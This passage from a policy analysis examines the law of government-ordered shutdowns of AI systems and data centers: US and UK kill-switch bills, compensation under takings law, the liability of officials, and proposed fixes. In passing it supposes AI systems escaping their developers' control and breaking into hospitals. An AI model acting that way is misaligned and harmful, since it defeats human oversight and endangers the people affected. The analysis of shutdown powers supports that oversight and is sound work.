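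The operator of the example facility would probably fall outside the bill because the $1.2 billion it earns a year comes from renting out computers. Only the company under the order can ask for reconsideration or go to the D.C. Circuit. If a large developer had to stop its model, the operator might keep collecting rent under its contract or might lose a customer, but it could not appeal in either case.

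The gap could also frustrate officials. If the customer whose system is breaking into hospitals earned $20 million a year, the secretary could not order it to stop, because it would be too small, and could not order the operator to switch off the machines either. Officials would need some other power to act against the data center.

### Rival bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary could act before an incident, and the power would cover development and internal use. This would make it more useful against a system about to escape its developer's control. But the secretary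 would be relying on a prediction, which is easier to get wrong, so a hearing before the order would be more valuable.

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. A company that shuts down its own system has no claim against the government, because there is no order to challenge. It also might wait too long when stopping would be expensive. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote, and Senator Rand Paul objected that a broad mandate could affect search engines and medical software (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Kennedy rejected Paul's offer of a committee to study the subject.

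Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause on all advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal safety agency. A pause that applies to every company would be easier to defend against a takings claim than an order against one company, for the same reasons the pandemic closures were.

### The British amendment

The British proposal would bind the owner of the data center. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister switch off data centers or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to reduce the risk and start monitoring before reopening.

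Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the government would give operators as much notice as possible, and that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. This protects operators better than 48 hours to write to the official who issued the order, at least when there is time for it, but in a sudden attack "as much notice as possible" could mean none. A judge could also apply A1P1, though press accounts of the amendment don't mention a right to payment.

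Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September and described it as a last resort (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government had not endorsed Sobel's version. On October 19 it tabled its own amendment, aimed at learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

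### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of the American bills by the start of December 2026. Any not passed before the new Congress meets on January 3 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu was pressing for a vote before then. His bill has better prospects in 2027 because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and House Democrats then elected him to their fourth-highest post, but President Trump could still veto it.

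| Proposal | Who decides on a shutdown | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland security secretary, after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce secretary, for an imminent risk | Trahan rewriting it in November, Obernolte not yet agreed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |
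| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by a general pause | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce Department, through export licenses | Passed the House in January |
| Amendments to the UK cyber bill | UK minister | Bill in the House of Lords in October |

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

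### Two older laws that mention payment

Congress addressed compensation in section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934. In a national emergency, section 606(c) lets the president close radio stations and some electronic devices and remove their equipment, or authorize a government department to use them. Section 606(d) gives similar powers over wire communications, but only in a war or under threat of one. Both subsections require "just compensation to the owners" when the government uses or controls the property. The payment procedure covers only "use or control", so an owner gets nothing under the statute if the president closes a station but the government does not use or control it.

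This is the distinction between the coal mines and the gold mines, and Congress wrote it into a statute before either dispute arose. The statute provides for quick payment. The president determines the amount and asks Congress for the money. An owner who thinks the sum is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest of what it believes it is owed. If the government ran the example facility for a month and the president set the compensation at $80 million, the operator could accept $60 million and sue for up to $30 million more.

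Section 606(c) is a poor fit for data centers, however, even though Bullock and colleagues noticed that it uses the word "devices." The president can close a device under this section only if it emits radio waves and is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. That wording dates from a time when officials feared that enemy bombers would follow radio signals, and it is hard to apply to a server. A data center might fit better as a facility for wire communication, but the president could close it on that basis only during a war or the threat of one.

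Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers decide whether to compensate owners. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, they can make regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament. These can allow officials to requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". Ministers did not use these powers even for COVID-19.

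Unlike H.R. 9917, the act has strict time limits. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. They must also be proportionate. Judges can strike them down for breaching A1P1, because the act classes them as subordinate legislation for human rights purposes. A minister who confiscated $3 billion of chips without compensation would have to justify not paying in court, even though the act expressly allows uncompensated confiscation.

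## Whether legal risk deters officials from ordering a shutdown

Owners can sue to block a shutdown order, to get compensation from the government, or to make the official who signed it pay personally. The official bears very little of this risk, though they may face public blame with or without a lawsuit. This weakens the argument, often made by governments that resist paying for shutdowns, that the prospect of a lawsuit would make officials hesitate when they most need to act.

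### Who pays when an order goes wrong

An injunction blocks a shutdown order but, apart from the embarrassment, leaves officials where they would have been had they never issued it. The owner still bears the losses from before the injunction. This seems to be a weak deterrent, since the government stopped the Revolution Wind offshore wind project a second time three months after a judge had blocked the first order.

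Compensation comes from public money. For a federal shutdown, it normally comes from the Judgment Fund rather than the agency's budget. A county has no such fund and must find the money itself.

The official always gets the blame, which can encourage or discourage a shutdown. Closing a harmless site angers its owner and customers, who know whom to complain about. Leaving a dangerous site running may lead to much greater harm, but perhaps only after the official has left office. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. An official avoiding blame might delay while the danger is only a forecast, then close far too much once an attack makes the news.

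| What can go wrong | Federal order | County order |
|---|---|---|
| A judge blocks the order | Owner bears the loss so far | Same, though the county may owe legal fees |
| A court awards compensation | Taxpayers nationwide pay | Local taxpayers or an insurer pay |
| The owner sues the official personally | Courts almost always dismiss the suit | Courts often dismiss it, and the employer usually pays if they do not |
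| The public blames the official | The official pays, perhaps with the job | Same |

### When officers paid for their own mistakes

Personal liability once gave officials a reason to hesitate. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), a trader followed the American army into Mexico to sell his goods. Lieutenant Colonel David Mitchell forced him to stay with the troops and took his wagons and mules, and the trader lost his property. A jury held Mitchell personally liable for about $90,000. Mitchell said he had obeyed his commander, but the Supreme Court held that an unlawful order does not excuse the officer who carries it out. Congress then paid the judgment. *Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (Pfander and Hunt, 2010) found that Congress often paid such judgments, but an officer could not count on it.

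Congress and the courts have since removed nearly all of that risk for federal officials. A 1988 statute makes them immune from most ordinary suits. The Supreme Court had allowed some suits against them for violating the Constitution since 1971, but it ruled out most of these in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022). Robert Boule, who ran an inn beside the Canadian border, said that a Border Patrol agent, Erik Egbert, had thrown him to the ground there and, after he complained, prompted the tax authorities to audit him. The Court refused to let him sue Egbert for damages. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that judges should not allow a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to create it, and that border security was such a reason. A secretary who closed a data center on national-security grounds could make the same argument.

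A federal statute allows suits against state and local officials, but qualified immunity protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. No court has decided a case about an AI shutdown, so an owner would struggle to meet that standard. Even officials who lose rarely pay damages themselves. *Police Indemnification* (Joanna Schwartz, 2014) examines civil rights cases against police in 44 of the largest US jurisdictions from 2006 to 2011. Officers contributed to the payment in 0.41 percent of about 9,225 cases that ended in the plaintiff's favor. They paid 0.02 percent of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs received, and their employers paid almost all the rest.

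### Executive Order 12630

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12630 in March 1988, after two Supreme Court rulings had strengthened owners' takings claims. It applies when a federal agency plans to restrict the use of private property to protect health or safety. The agency must first identify the risk as specifically as it can and show that the restriction would reduce it. The restriction should also be proportionate to how much the owner's use of the property contributes to the risk. The agency must also estimate what the government would owe if a court later found a taking.

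Charles Fried, Reagan's solicitor general, later wrote that Attorney General Edwin Meese and his advisers wanted to use the takings clause as a severe brake on regulation. Reagan's 1988 executive order, which tells agencies to assess whether their actions could be takings, has been a weak brake, partly because an owner cannot sue an agency for ignoring it. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed four agencies and found few written assessments. The government also paid little in takings cases against those agencies. Of the 44 cases that ended between 2000 and 2002, courts ordered payment in two, for about $4.2 million, and the government settled twelve for about $32.3 million.

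The order would hardly slow an emergency shutdown, because it lets an agency act first and write the assessment afterward. It also exempts military and foreign-affairs functions, and the Commerce Department might argue that this exemption covers its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

Requiring officials to record the government's possible liability could still improve a planned closure. Officials who wanted to take the example facility offline for 30 days would have to write down that the government might owe up to $90 million. They would then have a reason to compare that with the cost of switching off one average customer, about $450,000 for the same period.

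### Would having to pay change what officials do?

Economists who favor compensation argue that a government otherwise ignores costs that do not appear in its budget, a problem they call fiscal illusion. Officials who can close a whole site for free have no financial reason to spend a day finding the right 250 chips. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed that compensation can correct this but can also lead owners to invest too much in property the government may later need.

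Compensation can also make officials too timid, because an agency that pays for an order does not collect its benefits. Suppose closing the example facility for a month has a 10 percent chance of preventing $5 billion in damage. The closure is worth $500 million to the public and costs $90 million, but an agency that had to pay the $90 million from its own budget might not order it. In his dissent in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), Justice John Paul Stevens similarly feared that cautious local officials would avoid any rule that might lead to a claim for damages, even a health or safety rule.

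Daryl Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, thinks both arguments wrongly treat a government like a company. Company managers care about costs because they care about profit, but elected officials care about votes, so a bill affects them only if voters notice and object. An award of $4.2 billion for the example facility would cost about $12 per American, and few voters would trace it to the official who signed the order. Levinson adds that compensation can make a taking easier, because it pacifies the people with the most reason to fight it. The TotalEnergies buyout fits that description better than either of the other theories, since the government wanted the wind leases gone and paying was a way to end them.

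Levinson's argument is weaker for small governments. Christopher Serkin (2006), in *Big Differences for Small Governments*, argues that local governments are more sensitive to takings liability because one award can upset a small budget and local homeowners watch their tax bills closely. If Levinson and Serkin are both right, the prospect of paying compensation should deter a county much more than it deters a cabinet secretary.

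### What researchers have measured

Most evidence on "regulatory chill", the idea that governments hold back from regulating for fear of legal claims, comes from treaty arbitrations like Vattenfall's against Germany.

Tobacco provides a good test because many countries considered the same rules at about the same time. Philip Morris brought claims against Uruguay and Australia over cigarette packaging. In *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes*, Moehlecke (2020) found that while the disputes were pending, governments were slower to adopt the kinds of anti-smoking measures being challenged. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would require plain packaging but might wait for the outcome of the Australian cases. It passed the law in 2016, after Philip Morris had lost.

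Broader studies have reached different conclusions. Christine Côté's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics (2014) found no clear evidence that legal risk had deterred health, safety and environmental rules. Berge and Berger (2021) compared countries' environmental regulation before and after investors sued them. They found that the lawsuits deterred regulation only in countries with capable bureaucracies, perhaps because a government needs good lawyers to notice the risk. A widely quoted 2022 estimate that governments could face claims of up to $340 billion for limiting oil and gas projects does not show whether any government held back.

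A few officials have admitted that the cost of compensation held them back. Denmark decided in 2020 to end North Sea oil and gas extraction by 2050, and its climate minister, Dan Jørgensen, later said that an earlier date would have required very large payments to companies. This is evidence against Levinson's view, since a national government seems to have changed its plans because of the cost.

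Cordes and Weisbrod (1979) found that US states did less highway building when they had to pay more to the people they displaced.

All these decisions took months or years, which gave lawyers and budget officials time to object. There appears to be no study of whether the prospect of a claim delays an emergency closure, and one would be hard to design because nobody records the orders that officials considered but never issued. The available cases suggest that the prospect of a claim does not cause delay. Hesse's officials shut down Biblis despite their own specialists' legal objections, and the June 2026 order took Anthropic's models offline the same evening.

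In May 2025 the US Energy Department used an emergency order to make Consumers Energy keep a Michigan coal plant running, although the company and the grid operators had decided that it wasn't needed. The company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices, and lost over $100 million within months, according to *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026). Courts and regulators are still deciding whether the company's own customers or customers across the region should pay. The department is not among those who might have to pay, so it had little financial reason to hesitate.

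### Cutting the power to a data center

US law lets the Energy Department order a power plant to keep running in an emergency, but it is much less clear who can order an electricity company to stop supplying a customer. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an out-of-control AI system fast enough. Power grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, according to Heatmap's summary of the findings, *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026). If the companies involved refused, the authorities would realistically have to go to court.

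The Brown report covers what officials may legally do, not how they behave, so it does not show that fear of lawsuits deters them. It does identify a different reason for delay, which is that a customer may sue an electricity company that disconnects it unlawfully. A company that receives an order of doubtful legality might therefore hesitate to obey, even if the official did not hesitate to issue it.

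Colgan and colleagues limit their argument to a moderately dangerous system at an identifiable site. They accept that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. Legal doubt therefore matters most when the danger is serious but limited, and a mistaken shutdown is also easiest to regret in those cases.

### Hill County backs down

In May 2026, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, which has about 36,000 people, voted three to two to pause data center construction outside city limits for up to a year. The county attorney had warned them that Texas counties might not have that power. The county judge, who heads the commission, called the proposal "illegal" at the same meeting, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

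RCM Hill, a developer planning a 1,235-megawatt site in Hill County, Texas, sued on May 27 for $100 million over the county's data center moratorium. It argued that the county had exceeded its powers, taken its property and denied it due process. Eight days later the commissioners voted unanimously to repeal the moratorium and adopted a checklist for developers. FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit* reported that Commissioner Jim Holcomb explained his vote by citing the county's "exposure". RCM Hill dropped the lawsuit in July in return for $100,000 toward its legal fees (KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*).

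The $100 million claim came to about $2,800 per resident, so the repeal fits Serkin's prediction. The county settled for a thousandth of that sum, and no judge ruled on any of the claims. The takings claim looks weak after *Tahoe-Sierra*, because the pause lasted less than a month and the company had only contracted to buy the land. The company's argument about the county's powers was much stronger. *Machines Fight Back* (2026), by K&L Gates, a law firm that advises developers, predicted that this argument would be the main line of attack in Texas. The commissioners may have repealed the pause because they thought it was illegal, and the $100 million claim may have made repeal more urgent.

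The county judge, Shane Brassell, still called the pause a success because some of the less desirable projects had left and the county had gained time to write the checklist (FlaglerLive's *Texas County Rescinds Its Data Center Moratorium After $100 Million Lawsuit*). He admitted after the settlement that it felt like a loss, but added, "Somebody had to stand up for our citizens." His comments seem to fit Levinson's account of officials who weigh a payment against its political return.

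Some other Texas governments did draw back:

- In Angelina County, the county judge pointed to Hill County's lawsuit as a reason not to act, and also said that his county had no authority to stop construction (FOX 26 Houston's *East Texas county judge says state law limits options*).
- Hood County approved a project after a developer threatened to sue. Arauz Peña (2026), in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*, also quoted a land-use professor who expected no other county to try a moratorium.
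- The city of Taylor refused in July to act on a residents' petition for a ban, saying that state law does not let voters change zoning and that the state might sue. Residents then went to court because the city had not acted.

In June, the San Marcos city council voted four to three to bar new data centers within the city, although some officials expected a lawsuit (KERA News' *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (2026)). Texas cities have zoning powers and counties generally do not, so San Marcos had a sounder legal basis than Hill County but faced much the same prospect of a claim for money. This suggests that doubts about authority deterred the counties more than the possible cost of compensation did. But this evidence comes from a few news reports in one state, not a controlled comparison. The reports also all concern construction that had not begun, and an official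 who closes a working site during an attack is under very different pressure.

### Nexperia and trade retaliation

Nexperia, which belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, makes chips for cars and consumer electronics in the Netherlands. In late September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a Cold War-era law to take control of it, fearing that critical knowledge and production would leave Europe (IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026)). The order let the minister block or reverse the company's decisions while production continued.

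China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Honda had to stop making some cars, and other manufacturers searched for substitutes. Beijing lifted the block after Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October. The Dutch government gave up its control of Nexperia in November as a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

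The timing of the minister's withdrawal suggests that trade retaliation and diplomacy prompted it, rather than lawsuits. In October an Amsterdam court had suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration. Those measures stayed in force after the minister withdrew (Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026)). Because the court had already removed Wingtech's control, the order was probably easier for the minister to give up. In November 2026 the court went further, setting penalties of up to €300 million if Wingtech disobeys. Wingtech says it will appeal (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

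Retaliation harmed carmakers that had no part in the dispute, and no change to Dutch law could have protected the minister from it. An order that closed a foreign-owned data center, or cut off a model's foreign users as the June order did, could provoke similar retaliation.

### Proposed fixes

**Clear statutory authority** would address the problem the Brown report describes, and probably the one that stopped the Texas counties. Congress could name the official, the trigger and the companies that must obey. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* suggests a local version, in which a city approves a data center's energy supply only if the city may cut it in an emergency such as a heatwave. An operator that accepted this condition would struggle to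 claim a taking later, but a clause about power shortages would not cover a dangerous AI system.

A clear power is also easier to misuse. The Energy Department was acting under a statute when it ordered an unwanted coal plant in Michigan to stay open. Clear authority also does not reduce the compensation the government owes, and may slightly increase it, because the government could no longer argue that its official had acted without authority.

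**Immunity for companies that comply** would deal with the electricity company's hesitation. The Defense Production Act already protects a company from damages for obeying an order under that act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A shutdown law could copy this for utilities, network providers and data center operators. But the harmless customers would then usually have nobody to sue, because *Omnia* normally rules out a claim against the government. Immunity would also give companies less reason to question a bad order before obeying it. Lawmakers could limit this second problem by protecting only companies that received the order in writing from a named official.

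**Fixed compensation schedules** would let officials know the cost of a shutdown in advance and spare owners years in court. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers a standard value per bird for flocks killed to control bird flu, partly to encourage them to report infections early. A schedule for AI data centers could pay an operator for depreciation but not for lost sales. For the example facility, that would be about $55 million for a 30-day closure. The operator would bear the other $35 million, which would give it a reason to prevent the next incident.

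Such a schedule might pay operators who caused the danger. The department has begun to require biosecurity audits of farms that have had outbreaks, and an AI law could similarly refuse payment to an operator that had ignored basic security. Prices would be harder to set for model weights, since a model can lose most of its value in six months. And if Levinson is right, a schedule might lead to more shutdowns, since operators who know they will be paid have less reason to resist.

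Fast review after a shutdown would limit the damage from a mistake without delaying the order. If a judge or an independent panel had to decide within five days, as the strip-mining law required for requests to reopen, a mistaken closure of the example facility would cost at most about $15 million.

A drawback of fast review is that judges who must rule in five days on a technical dispute, perhaps with secret evidence, may simply accept what officials tell them. The law would also have to forbid irreversible steps, such as deleting weights, until the review ended. Fast review could affect officials' behavior too, because a reversal within the week, while the closure was still in the news, would tie the mistake to the person who signed the order. Without fast review, that person would probably have moved on before a court awarded any money.
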